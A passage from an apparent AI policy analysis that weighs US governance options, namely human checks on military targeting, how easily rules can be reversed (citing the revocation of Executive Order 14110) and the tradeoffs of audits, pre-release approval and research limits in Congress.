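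| Human checks on targets and nuclear warnings | Military use | Months | Low for a country's own forces | High |

Making a rule easy to reverse limits the damage if it turns out to be bad, but also makes it easier to lose if it is good. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 less than 15 months after President Biden signed it. Failing to act can also have irreversible consequences, for example if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model.

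Most of these options don't compete for political attention. Health officials can buy respirators while the Commerce Department tracks chips, and the armed forces can change how they approve targets without a vote in Congress. The choice between modest and strict rules is hardest for audits, approval before release and limits on research, because Congress would probably cover all three in one law on frontier AI and might not return to the subject for years.
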